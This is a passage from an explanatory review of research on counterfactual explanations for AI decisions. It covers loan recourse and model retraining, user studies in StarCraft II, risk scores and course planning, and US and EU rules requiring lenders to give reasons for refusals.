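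APΔS seems to avoid the trade-off between closeness and stability, since its counterfactuals were both closer and far more stable than those from Wachter and colleagues' search. But its success depended on the data. On medical records about breast cancer, its counterfactuals remained valid for 94 per cent of the small weight shifts it is designed to handle, but for only 11 per cent of the networks trained from a new random start. Across the four datasets, the small shifts changed about 1 per cent of the models' predictions, while training from a new start changed nearly 5 per cent. A guarantee against small shifts therefore offers little protection to an applicant whose bank trains a new model from scratch. The benchmark also left out causal effects and unchangeable inputs, so even RobX's perfect score does not mean that applicants could follow the advice.

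Advice from a counterfactual explanation can stop working because people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that uses a model to choose software engineers for interviews. The model has learned that good candidates often have a master's degree or are very active on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The company tells rejected candidates to get a degree or post more code. They would learn something from a degree, but they can post code every day with simple automated tools. If many candidates use these tools, activity on GitHub stops indicating skill, the retrained model no longer uses it, and the company rejects the people who followed its advice to post more code.

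An applicant can lower their credit utilisation by asking for a higher credit limit, without reducing their debt. If thousands did so, low utilisation would also become less useful to the bank for predicting who repays.

Moving further past the boundary helps little here, because the retrained model may ignore the input altogether. Karimi and colleagues' method does not solve the problem either, since it finds the easiest way to change the model's output, whether or not the applicant becomes more likely to repay. König and colleagues recommend advising only changes to the causes of the outcome that the model predicts, such as the degree in their example. In their experiments, recommendations restricted in this way stayed valid in a wide range of simulated settings, while those from ordinary counterfactuals and the causal method often failed. To use this approach, a bank would have to know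 what makes people repay their loans, which it does not need to know to build a model that predicts who will.

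## Counterfactual explanations for the person who decides

A counterfactual could help a loan officer decide on an application by showing what the model's recommendation depends on. She has little use for a plan to reduce the applicant's debts over the next year, because she has to decide on the application in front of her.

The argument for counterfactual explanations comes from psychology. People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. The officer who asks why the model recommended refusal wants to know why it did not recommend approval. Researchers call the actual outcome the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) cites two papers from 2019, by the computer scientist Tim Miller and the psychologist Ruth Byrne, for the idea that counterfactuals are intuitive because people reason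 with such contrasts every day.

But people do not consider every alternative. Suppose some flowers die because the gardener did not water them. They would also have survived if the Queen of England had watered them, but nobody would offer that as the explanation. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) use this classic example in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* to show that software has to pick, from all the true counterfactuals, the ones that people find relevant. They considered this an unsolved problem.

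A well-chosen counterfactual could show the officer how close the case is to the model's decision boundary. If the model would have approved a loan of 19,500 instead of 20,000, the decision was close, and the applicant's hospital stay may be enough reason for the officer to overrule the refusal. If it would have approved only 4,000, she needs a stronger reason. She could also judge whether the change makes sense. If one more missed payment would have led to approval, she should distrust the model.

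*Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?* (Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai, 2023) reports an experiment in which some participants used counterfactuals when judging whether defendants would commit another crime before trial. One participant usually lowered the risk score of defendants who were close to the age at which the model would have rated them as less risky. Another noticed that the model would have given a defendant a lower score if he had had more juvenile charges. This looks like a flaw in the model, although something else may have lowered the score, because the software could change several facts at once.

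### An unreliable partner in StarCraft II

A team led by the company Charles River Analytics in DARPA's explainable AI programme tested counterfactuals in a task that people shared with an AI. The team used a small custom scenario in StarCraft II, a computer game in which players command troops in real time. The player had two groups of five marines to defend a base against waves of three enemies, and could control both groups or hand one to the AI. Druce and colleagues had planted faults that made the AI fail in about a third of the waves. Whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines, one fault made the AI's marines stop attacking and walk towards the enemy.

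XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a page in an online collection of explainable AI software, describes how the team's system, CAMEL, produces an explanation:

1. It turns the raw game data into facts that a person can understand, such as the number of enemies in the top half of the screen.
2. A causal model predicts the AI's action from these facts. The team built this model from several hundred recorded episodes of the AI's play, and it was over 99 per cent accurate on data held back for testing.
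3. The software looks for facts that would have changed the predicted action if they had been different.
4. It puts the result into a sentence, for instance that the AI would have moved somewhere else if there had been more than two enemies in the top half.

Players read these sentences in a review after the game, alongside a replay, because the team considered the AI too complex to explain in real time.

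CAMEL's counterfactuals are less certain than those for a loan model, which a bank can check by running the model again. CAMEL uses a second model to predict what the AI would have done, and even if that second model is accurate on recorded games, it may be wrong about situations that never occurred in them.

The participants had 50 to 100 hours of experience with the game. They played alone, then with the AI, and then with the AI again after seeing explanations. Druce and colleagues report that the explanations helped people better understand when the AI would fail and raised their scores, with no significant improvement without explanations. People also got better at choosing when to use the AI. Some worked around its faults by positioning their troops to draw enemies out of the part of the map where it failed.

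This is a better result than a high trust rating, since people used what they had learned. But neither Druce and colleagues nor Charles River Analytics' own summary, *CAMEL*, gives the number of participants. Everyone also saw the explanations last, when they had the most practice. The explanations came with a guided tutorial in which participants read them aloud, reflected on them and saw contrasting examples of the AI playing well and badly. This training might have helped even without counterfactuals. The planted faults also suited the method because each followed a simple rule, while faults that arise in ordinary training may be much messier.

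Even with this help, some people understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human player would fail in that way. Others no longer wanted to use the AI at all after seeing it make a few bad mistakes.

Two other studies of game-playing agents also found benefits in explanations based on causal models. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), 120 people watched agents play StarCraft II, and these explanations did better than two other kinds. In *CausalXRL* (2026), people who could see a causal model of an agent's behaviour answered questions more accurately, though they sometimes found the model's feedback loops hard to interpret.

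### Higher ratings without better answers

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared counterfactuals with six other kinds of explanation and with no explanation. They asked 286 people multiple-choice questions about the preferences and actions of imaginary characters. A virtual agent suggested an answer to each question and was wrong on five of the 14 main questions. Each counterfactual explanation named the second most likely answer and described how the story would have to change for the agent to choose it. The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves, so poor software cannot account for the results.

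Participants rated how well they understood the agent and its explanations on a questionnaire with a maximum score of 210. Those shown counterfactuals averaged 177, those shown no explanation 158, and those shown probability scores 145. The difference between the first two groups was significant, with a standardised effect size of 0.70. However, the groups did not differ significantly in how many questions they answered correctly, how much they trusted the agent, or how often they followed its right or wrong suggestions.

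The comparison with the no-explanation group is also hard to interpret, because many of the questions were about explanations that group had not received. With about 36 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large differences, so it could have missed a modest effect on accuracy.

### More scepticism about all advice

*Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, by Lee and Chew, provides some of the most favourable evidence. Seven therapists and ten laypeople watched videos of stroke patients raising a hand to the mouth and rated the quality of the movement. They then saw an AI's rating with an explanation and could change their own. In one condition, the explanation was a chart of the three most important features. In the other, participants saw the same chart and also read what would have changed the AI's rating, such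 as a smaller range of movement at the elbow. Everyone rated eight cases in each condition, and the AI was wrong in five of them.

Lee and Chew report that counterfactuals reduced over-reliance on wrong advice by 21 per cent. This figure is actually the net rise in correct decisions, 29 out of 136, which combines a large gain with a smaller loss:

| | Number of decisions | Change when counterfactuals were added |
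|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected | 85 | 39 more |
| Right advice accepted | 51 | 10 fewer |
| **Correct decisions** | **136** | **29 more** |

People therefore rejected wrong advice more often by 46 percentage points and right advice more often by 20 points. This improved decisions overall in the experiment only because the AI was wrong so often. With the same two changes and an AI that was right 83 per cent of the time, people would gain about 8 correct decisions in every 100 and lose about 16. The gains and losses would be equal if the AI were right 70 per cent of the time. Lee and Chew's model did better than that in ordinary testing, with average scores of 0.93 and 0.79 on the two parts of the assessment (on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1). People would probably be less sceptical of a better AI, so the calculation is not a forecast, but it shows that the 21 per cent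 would not carry over to normal use.

The counts also call for caution because they compare only people's final decisions. Participants gave a rating before seeing the AI's advice as well, and wrong advice lowered therapists' performance from that starting point by 8.6 points with the chart alone and by 2.8 points when they also had counterfactuals. For laypeople, the drops were 18.0 and 14.0 points. The drops differ by 4 to 6 points between the two conditions, much less than the 46-point gap in the counts, so part of that gap may have existed before anyone saw an explanation.

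The counterfactuals added an average of 18 seconds to each decision, which took 57 seconds without them. Participants also found the system less useful and more frustrating, and their average trust in it was 45 out of 100, compared with 74 for the chart alone. Lee and Chew point out that 45 is closer to the AI's actual success rate of 37.5 per cent. The comparison is loose because a trust score does not estimate accuracy, but lower trust was appropriate for an AI that was usually wrong.

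### Defendants and risk scores

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 559 people who each rated 30 defendants' risk of committing another crime before trial. They trained a model on real court records and assigned participants to six groups. One group saw only the defendant's profile, while the others also saw the model's risk score, either alone or with one of four explanations. The table shows how much of the model's advantage over unaided people each group achieved, where 0 means no better than people without the model and 1 means as good as the model itself:

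| What people saw besides the profile | Share of the model's advantage |
|---|---|
| Risk score only | 0.56 |
| Risk score and full feature attribution | 0.54 |
| Risk score and only the strongest feature in each direction | 0.47 |
| Risk score and three counterfactuals that could change any of six facts | 0.45 |
| Risk score and three counterfactuals that could change only age, earlier convictions and type of charge | 0.38 |

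None of the explanations significantly improved predictions overall compared with the risk score alone. But when the model was wrong, only people who saw counterfactuals that could change any of the six facts made better predictions than people who saw just the score. They were also the only group whose opinion of the model's accuracy matched the accuracy they had experienced. Since their overall predictions were no better, they may have done slightly worse when the model was right, much like the people in Lee and Chew's study. The researchers tested many outcomes in five groups, so a few significant results could be due to chance.

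Participants had more complaints about the counterfactuals than about the feature attributions. One said they showed "how the algorithm could have decided differently but not why". Another started ignoring them because they involved extreme ages or very large numbers of convictions. DiCE generated these counterfactuals, and it gives up some closeness to the real case to make them more varied. Restricting the counterfactuals to three facts did not help. People rated the restricted versions the least useful explanation, and some objected to the emphasis on age.

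### Single points and ranges

A range of counterfactuals might be more informative than a single one, because it shows a set of changes that would alter the output. Röber and colleagues tested this with 236 people who estimated house prices with help from an AI. One group saw no explanation, one saw feature attributions, one saw a single counterfactual and one saw a range. The counterfactuals described changes that would have lowered the AI's predicted price by 50,000.

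In the first 20 trials, participants saw the AI's prediction and estimated the true price. The effects on their errors, roughly in standard deviations, were:

| Explanation | Change in error compared with no explanation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | −0.097 | 0.163 |
| Single counterfactual | −0.123 | 0.079 |
| Range | −0.164 | below 0.05 |

Only ranges did significantly better than no explanation. The differences between the three types of explanation were not significant, so the study does not support the abstract's conclusion that ranges are clearly superior to the other types. Ranges and single counterfactuals fall on opposite sides of the threshold for significance when compared with no explanation, but the gap between them is only 0.041. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the four groups, although the abstract describes a within-subjects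 design, in which each person would have tried every type.

Ranges probably did not improve people's understanding of the AI. In the next 20 trials, participants had to predict the AI's estimate before seeing it, and no group did this significantly better than another. In the last 30 trials, they could let the AI estimate the price or do it themselves. People who had seen ranges chose the AI more often than people who had seen no explanation, though not when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about the house. The AI's estimates were generally better than people's own, so ranges may have reduced errors in the first part simply by keeping people closer to the AI's estimates.

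Earlier experiments on single counterfactuals had mixed results. Röber and colleagues cite several in which counterfactuals improved people's performance, including one by Kuhl and colleagues from 2023, and others in which counterfactuals did not improve understanding. A 2022 study by Warren and colleagues appears in both groups. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) examines whether AI models can stand in for human participants. Its benchmark is a human result in which counterfactuals ranked first, causal explanations second and the control condition last. Haag's meta-analysis, however, found that the average effect of counterfactuals on decisions was close to zero.

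### Counterfactuals from the person to the machine

People can also give counterfactuals to a machine to teach it how they decide. Ramon Alaman, Lafond and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Counterfactual for AI-Assisted Decision Support*, tried this with the Cognitive Shadow, a system that learns how a person usually decides and alerts them when a new decision does not fit that pattern. The system could warn a pilot who makes an unusual choice because they are tired or distracted.

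The task was to steer a simulated aircraft around bad weather while saving fuel. The system is meant for pilots, but the 44 participants were students and university employees. They chose among four options in 130 cases. In another 20, they also named their second choice and then changed one fact to make it the better option. For example, someone who preferred to pass the storm on the left might reduce the fuel needed to pass on the right until they preferred the right. The original and changed cases should then lie on either side of the person's decision boundary, where examples ought to be most informative.

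For half the participants, the system learned only from ordinary choices. For the other half, the 20 counterfactuals replaced 20 of the ordinary choices. The system then predicted people's first choices in 20 new cases. It was right 71.8 per cent of the time with ordinary choices and 58.9 per cent with counterfactuals, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

Differences between the two groups of people may explain much of this gap. Everyone had produced counterfactuals, so the researchers could train both versions of the model for each participant. The average was then 67.5 per cent without counterfactuals and 63.6 per cent with them, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.06).

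The further people's counterfactuals were from the original cases, the less the model gained from them (a correlation of −0.34). People who made large changes also rejected the system's recommendations more often. Most participants had difficulty staying close to their boundary. Röber and colleagues mention a similar finding with images, where people who made their own counterfactuals produced broad, typical examples. Ramon Alaman and colleagues plan to let the AI propose counterfactuals and ask people only to confirm them.

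### When a counterfactual can help

These results suggest showing counterfactuals to decision-makers mainly where the AI is often wrong or its errors have serious consequences, because counterfactuals may make people more sceptical of good advice as well as bad. The changes in a counterfactual should be small and involve facts the decision-maker understands. Decision-makers also need time to read the explanations, and probably some training, as the StarCraft players had.

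Explanations are also more useful when people can act on them. Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, asked 17 people to compare explanations of events in an automated home, such as a lamp that turns on unexpectedly. Participants preferred a simple statement of the cause when short of time, and a counterfactual when they wanted to fix the problem. The study was small and measured preferences, but it fits the StarCraft result, where players could keep their marines or lure the enemy elsewhere. A loan officer can't change an applicant's history, but she can offer a smaller loan if the counterfactual shows that the amount made the difference.

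Finally, the AI has to respond consistently to changes. Before they used StarCraft, Druce and colleagues tried to explain an AI that played the Atari game Amidar about as well as a person. It seemed to dodge enemies cleverly, but their software could not produce sensible counterfactuals for its moves. When the researchers removed enemies or moved the player elsewhere on the board, the AI's score collapsed. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations and had no general rule that a counterfactual could reveal.

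The same weakness appeared in several other games and training methods. Variety in training helped. In a game built to provide many different levels, an AI trained on 10,000 variants could handle about 90 per cent of new ones with one training method and 80 per cent with another. Before trying to explain an AI, designers can therefore check how it copes with altered situations and train it on more of them if necessary.

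## Counterfactual explanations for the person the decision is about

A loan officer uses a counterfactual explanation as one more piece of evidence about a single recommendation, which she can overrule immediately if she doubts it. The applicant can only change something about his situation, apply again and wait for another answer. He may spend a year and a good deal of money following the explanation.

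The applicant knows things the bank does not, such as whether he could work more hours, but the bank usually won't show him its model. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) distinguishes two purposes of explaining a refusal, which are to justify it by telling him what counted against him and to help him get a different answer next time. The same facts may not serve both purposes. Suppose his income is far too low, but he could still be approved if he paid off a credit card. Telling him only about the card would be useful, but he wouldn't learn that the model treats his income as a serious weakness.

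### What must hold for the advice to work

Advice from a counterfactual helps an applicant only if four conditions hold:

| Condition | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| This applicant can make the change | His employer has no extra shifts to offer |
| He knows what else will change as a result | A better-paid job sets his length of employment back to zero |
| The model stays the same until he reapplies | The bank retrains it while he is paying off his debts |
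| The change improves his real prospects as well as his score | He gets a higher credit limit, which lowers his credit utilisation but not his debt |

Barocas and colleagues trace many failures to explanations that list changes to a model's inputs rather than actions a person can take. "Increase your income" could mean changing jobs, asking for a raise or working longer hours, and each has different side effects. Suppose a model gives 0.05 points for every thousand dollars of income and 0.1 points for every year in the current job. An applicant who has been in his job for five years is 0.9 points short, so the counterfactual is an income 18 thousand dollars higher. If he earns that by moving to a new employer, he gains 0.9 points but loses 0.5, and is refused again. If he stays for two more years, he gains 0.2 points and needs a raise of only 14 thousand dollars.

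Time also affects which advice is best. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, an applicant could qualify for a loan by earning 5,000 dollars more or by staying in his job for six more months. If the raise would take six months of gruelling work, he might as well wait. But if he needs the loan now and can move straight into a better-paid job, the advice about income is more useful.

The applicant cannot stop the bank from changing its model. In the test of changed credit models described earlier, only about half still approved the standard nearest counterfactual. A bank could remove this risk by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period, but it would then have to lend to some people its newer model rates as bad risks.

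Barocas and colleagues list further assumptions that are easy to overlook. One is that following the advice affects only this decision, but an applicant who empties his savings to pay off a loan may be approved and then be unable to pay for a car repair. Another is that the outcome is either yes or no, although an approval can come with an interest rate he can't afford. A third is that going beyond the recommended change never hurts an applicant's chances.

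To give an applicant suitable advice, a bank has to judge what is good for him, and to judge well it has to ask about his life. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox in this, because an explanation meant to respect his autonomy leads the bank either to decide for him or to intrude on his privacy.

### Choosing courses for rejected applicants

In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) tested what happens when the algorithm lacks a fact that matters to the applicant. They compared counterfactuals with *reason codes*, short ranked lists of the factors that counted most, similar to those lenders already use.

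Participants played career counsellors for students whom an algorithm had refused an internship. Each student had between zero and five stars in each of four skills, and every course added one star. The counsellor could choose up to four courses over three semesters. The plan had to get the student accepted as early as possible, because the student was short of money and might be evicted. A successful plan earned the participant a bonus of 5 cents if it took two semesters and 1 cent if it took three.

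The counterfactual described the nearest set of skills that the algorithm would have accepted. The reason codes listed the three most important skills in order. Neither accounted for the course timetable, which the researchers varied. With a matching timetable, a student could finish the courses needed for the counterfactual's skills within two semesters. With a clashing timetable, those courses took three semesters, although another successful combination took two.

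The first experiment compared reason codes with one counterfactual. The second compared them with a feature attribution, a bar chart of how much each skill counted, and the third with two counterfactuals side by side. Everyone used both kinds of explanation in their experiment. In each pair of figures below, the second is for reason codes, and an asterisk marks a significant difference:

| Compared with reason codes | People analysed | Students accepted | Semesters, matching timetable | Semesters, clashing timetable |
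|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 100 | 78.5% / 77.2% | 2.00 / 2.08* | 2.90 / 2.47* |
| Feature attribution | 100 | 81.0% / 79.2% | 2.09 / 2.06 | 2.62 / 2.52* |
| Two counterfactuals | 102 | 88.1% / 72.3%* | 2.00 / 2.01 | 2.95 / 2.36* |

Upadhyay and colleagues expected the counterfactual to get more students accepted, since it named a combination that was certain to work. It did not, apparently because people could work out a good plan from the ranked list. When the timetable clashed, the counterfactual led to much later acceptance (effect size 0.61, where 0.5 is large). Every successful plan took two or three semesters. With the counterfactual, the average was 2.90, so only about one in ten took two semesters, compared with about half with reason codes.

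Most participants who saw the counterfactual copied its courses. Those with reason codes mentioned time more often, and many moved on to the second most important skill if the first was available only later. The counterfactual had a small advantage when the timetable matched (effect of 0.38), but it saved only 0.08 of a semester on average.

The feature attribution gave more information than the reason codes but did slightly worse with the clashing timetable (0.27). Some participants saw that one bar was twice as long as the others and insisted on that skill even though it meant waiting.

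Showing two counterfactuals got more students accepted (0.51) but worsened the delay when the timetable clashed (0.75). The experiment also had a third timetable, in which only one of the two counterfactuals fitted into two semesters. Participants usually picked that one, and their plans were faster than with reason codes (2.13 semesters against 2.34). Showing two options therefore helps if one of them happens to suit the person.

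The semester figures cover only successful plans. In the third experiment, reason codes produced faster plans with the clashing timetable, but across all timetables 28 per cent of plans based on them failed, compared with 12 per cent of those based on two counterfactuals. A student able to wait might therefore prefer the counterfactuals. The first experiment had no such trade-off, because acceptance was about equal.

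Participants' preferences did not match these results. In each experiment, about three quarters of participants (74, 76 and 75 per cent) preferred the other explanation to reason codes. They liked the counterfactuals' exact numbers, while some of the minority said reason codes left them more choice.

The reason codes in this task were unusually helpful because they ranked skills by their weight in the model. A course in the top skill added 0.8 to a student's score, compared with 0.2 for a course in the bottom one, so people could see from the list which course would help most. A lender's reasons may not show which change would help an applicant most. The participants were also not rejected applicants, and the researchers had designed the clashing timetable to make the counterfactual a poor choice.

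Upadhyay and colleagues reply that if counterfactuals can fail in such a simple task, they can also fail in real life, where an algorithm has even less information about people's circumstances. This is a persuasive warning, but it does not show how often real applicants would be worse off. With access to the timetable, the software could have recommended the two-semester plan.

### Whether people want the smallest change

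Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, tested whether people would choose the nearest counterfactual. In a pilot study, 20 people imagined that a bank had refused them a loan and chose between two pieces of advice in each of 20 cases. One was nearer by the usual measure, and the other was nearer after the researchers had weighted each change by how hard they thought it was.

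When the usual measure and one based on the researchers' guesses about difficulty disagreed about which of two pieces of advice was nearer, people chose the one favoured by the usual measure in 63.81 per cent of cases, where chance would give 50. The usual measure therefore predicted people's choices poorly, and the researchers' guesses predicted them even less well. One participant, for example, would rather have moved from a private employer to the government than borrowed less. Because the percentage covers only these disagreements, it does not show how often people would choose the nearest option from a full list.

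The main study replaced the researchers' weights with personal ones. In a first session, 41 people made 25 choices, from which the researchers estimated how hard each person found each kind of change. In a second session, participants chose between the nearest advice by the usual measure and advice that was nearer by their own weights, and they picked the latter 80.2 per cent of the time. In the earlier loan example, earning more had a distance of 1.2 and using less credit 1.125. If the applicant finds using less credit twice as hard as the standard weight implies, its distance becomes 2.25 and earning more is clearly the better advice.

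Participants also had limits beyond which they rejected a change. One said an income rise of more than 20 per cent would require a new job. Choudhury and colleagues combined limits and weights into a model that predicted 27 of 32 choices, but they developed it from the same study, so it needs testing on other people.

Tominaga and colleagues recruited 362 employees in Japan who were interested in a car loan, had them apply for an imaginary one using their real details, and refused them all. Each person then rated five plans for getting approval. The size of the changes in a plan did not affect whether people accepted it as a reasonable explanation for the refusal, but it did affect their willingness to carry it out. Willingness was highest for the smallest changes, fell as the changes grew, and then levelled off.

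A small change can be good advice but a poor justification, because it can make the refusal look absurd. One participant responded "That's it?" to a plan that only required a university degree instead of a junior college one. Another gave the highest rating to an explanation that compared him with a company president, commenting that their careers were too different.

The study's design limits what it shows about justification. The imaginary bank refused every loan larger than a quarter of the applicant's income, but the researchers left income out of the plans to keep people from focusing on it. They took the plans from the profiles of people who earned a third more. None of the plans included the real reason for the refusal, so participants were right if they doubted that a little more teleworking would have won them the loan.

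Researchers often compare methods for generating counterfactuals by computed measures of quality instead of asking people. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, checked seven such measures against 167 people's ratings of 85 counterfactuals about poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Across all 85, only one measure correlated significantly with rated quality, at 0.31. It compares how close the changed case is to examples of the desired class and to examples of other classes. The number and size of the changes had correlations below 0.1.

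The results also differed by subject. Several measures had moderate to strong negative correlations with the ratings for mushrooms, while most correlations for obesity were positive. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people wanted small changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive ones for obesity. However, their rating scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", so the conclusion holds only if they reversed the scores before the analysis. Combining several measures did not predict the ratings reliably either. With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per subject, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations, and people rating an explanation about a mushroom have nothing to act on. The study gives stronger grounds for distrusting the computed measures than for inferring what a refused applicant wants.

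### People who can change very little

Ruling out the changes that an applicant cannot make may, as mentioned earlier, leave him without advice that works. Budde and colleagues measured how often this happens, using simulated loan applicants who could in principle change four things: their income, their savings, and the amount and duration of the loan. The researchers then reduced the number that each applicant could change. They used an exact search, which considered only realistic profiles, and a much faster neural network, which merely favoured them:

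| Things the applicant can change | Exact search finds advice that works | Neural network's advice works | Neural network's advice is realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 99.9% | 89% |
| 3 | 80% | 99.5% | 69% |
| 2 | 54% | 99.1% | 48% |
| 1 | 22% | 84% | 26% |

The neural network appears to help almost everyone, but it often recommends profiles that are less typical of real applicants than the applicant's own. The exact search is less misleading, and it showed that nearly four in five applicants who could change only one thing had no realistic way to win approval.

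No real people took part, so these percentages are not estimates for actual borrowers. But the pattern is worrying, because people with little money or time may be refused most often and also have the fewest options. Choosing counterfactuals better would not be enough for them. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest paying more attention to ways of contesting a decision, such as an appeal. For instance, an applicant who missed payments because he was in hospital may have a good case for approval without changing anything.

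### The case for counterfactuals

The strongest argument for counterfactuals is that the reasons usually given instead can be very vague. If a bank refuses an applicant and gives "length of residence" as the reason, he does not know how long would have been enough. A counterfactual would tell him, and the bank can produce one without simplifying or publishing its model.

Many of the failures above concern a single nearest counterfactual, but defenders of counterfactual explanations can offer more than one. Wachter and colleagues suggested showing several, and pairing a change in income with a change of career to keep the advice realistic. The higher acceptance rate with two counterfactuals supports showing more than one.

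Showing applicants ranges of values may help as well. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues had 252 people take the role of loan applicants. Those who saw ranges that would lead to approval reported understanding the system better than those who saw single points, and they did better on twelve test questions. They were also more confident in their answers. Presenting the explanation as numbers, text or a picture made no significant difference to understanding. These results are more encouraging than those of the experiment with house prices, in which ranges did not help people predict the AI's estimates. But applicants need to be able to make the required changes as well as understand them.

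### Gaming and secrecy

Lenders worry that applicants will use explanations to game the model by improving their scores without becoming more likely to repay. Barocas and colleagues treat gaming as another result of the gap between inputs and actions. The lender names an input and assumes applicants will change it as the lender intends, but there are often easier ways to change it, such as asking for a higher credit limit.

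Gaming can also hurt the applicant. If he gets a loan he cannot repay, he may end up with more debt and a worse record than if the bank had refused him again. Both sides therefore benefit from advice about changes that actually make repayment more likely.

Several counterfactuals give an applicant more choice but also reveal more of the model. In the earlier example with two inputs, the bank could tell an applicant that it would have approved him with an income of 58 thousand and a utilisation of 60 per cent, or with 40 thousand and 37.5 per cent. If he knows that the rule is a straight line and that both points lie on it, he can work out the whole rule:

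income needed = 10 + 0.8 × utilisation

He can now predict the bank's decision for anyone. A similar rule with twenty inputs would generally require twenty such points, and a more complex model would require many more, but applicants could pool their letters to gather enough points. Barocas and colleagues expect firms not to adopt explanations that expose their models this way.

Secrecy also has a drawback, because the bank can more easily steer applicants, for example towards taking out another of its products. How much secrecy is justified depends on the inputs. If people can improve an input only by becoming better borrowers, the bank loses little by revealing it. If they can change it without becoming better borrowers, as with activity on GitHub in the hiring example, the model has a weakness, and secrecy hides it without fixing it.

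### What lenders must tell people in the United States

US law required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit long before machine learning became common. The current rules are in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's manual *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (July 2026), a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to request those reasons.

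According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a lender may not simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, because that is too vague. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and must include every principal reason. This applies even if the applicant cannot see how a factor, such as "age of automobile", relates to creditworthiness. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

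Lenders may choose among several methods of selecting the reasons. One is to find the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average of people who only just passed. Another uses the average of all applicants. With the earlier two-input model and made-up averages, the methods disagree:

| | Points for income | Points for utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| This applicant | 2.0 | −2.4 |
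| Average of those who just passed | 2.2 | −1.7 |
| Average of all applicants | 3.0 | −2.0 |

The applicant is furthest behind on utilisation, by 0.7 points, when compared with those who just passed, but furthest behind on income, by 1.0, when compared with everyone. In a model with twenty inputs, the choice of method could determine which reasons appear in the letter.

Neither method is designed to find the easiest way to win approval, so the legal reasons may differ from the nearest counterfactual. A bank that sent only that counterfactual might break the rule against leaving out a principal reason, because a small change in one factor can be enough for approval even if another factor counted more against the applicant. It would be safer to give the principal reasons and add a counterfactual as advice.

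The bureau had issued two circulars on how these rules apply to algorithms, one in 2022 and one in 2023. In the second, it made clear that lenders have the same duties when they use "black-box" models they may not fully understand, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023). The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the bureau withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the 2023 circular among the documents withdrawn at the same time. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* notes that the bureau said the withdrawals were not necessarily final.

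The withdrawals removed the bureau's guidance on algorithms but left the regulation in place. The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, but the changes concerned discrimination, statements that discourage applicants, and special credit programmes. The July manual still includes the duty to give specific reasons, and neither the manual nor the commentary exempts complex models.

### What the EU Court of Justice decided

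The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice explained what this means on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough.

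The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible enough for her to understand which of her data the agency had used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

The court added that it might be sufficient to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and colleagues had proposed in 2017 as a way to meet the regulation's requirements. But the court let the Austrian court decide what was sufficient in her case, and did not say that one counterfactual would always be enough. The right is also meant to let people challenge a decision, and to do that she may need to know about data that a counterfactual leaves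 out.

The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The duty may therefore still apply to a bank where loan officers make the final decision, if they nearly always follow the score.

The 2025 ruling also limits how far companies can rely on secrecy. If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much that person may see.

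## Ways of presenting advice that make people check it

A bank that wants its loan officers to make real decisions, rather than just pass on a credit score, needs them to check the model's advice. Explaining the advice does not reliably make them check it. Researchers have also tried changing when the advice appears, whether the AI makes a recommendation, and which cases go to a person.

A useful method must do more than make people more sceptical. It has to prevent more wrong decisions than it causes, and it must be quick and pleasant enough for people to keep using it.

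### Thinking before seeing the advice

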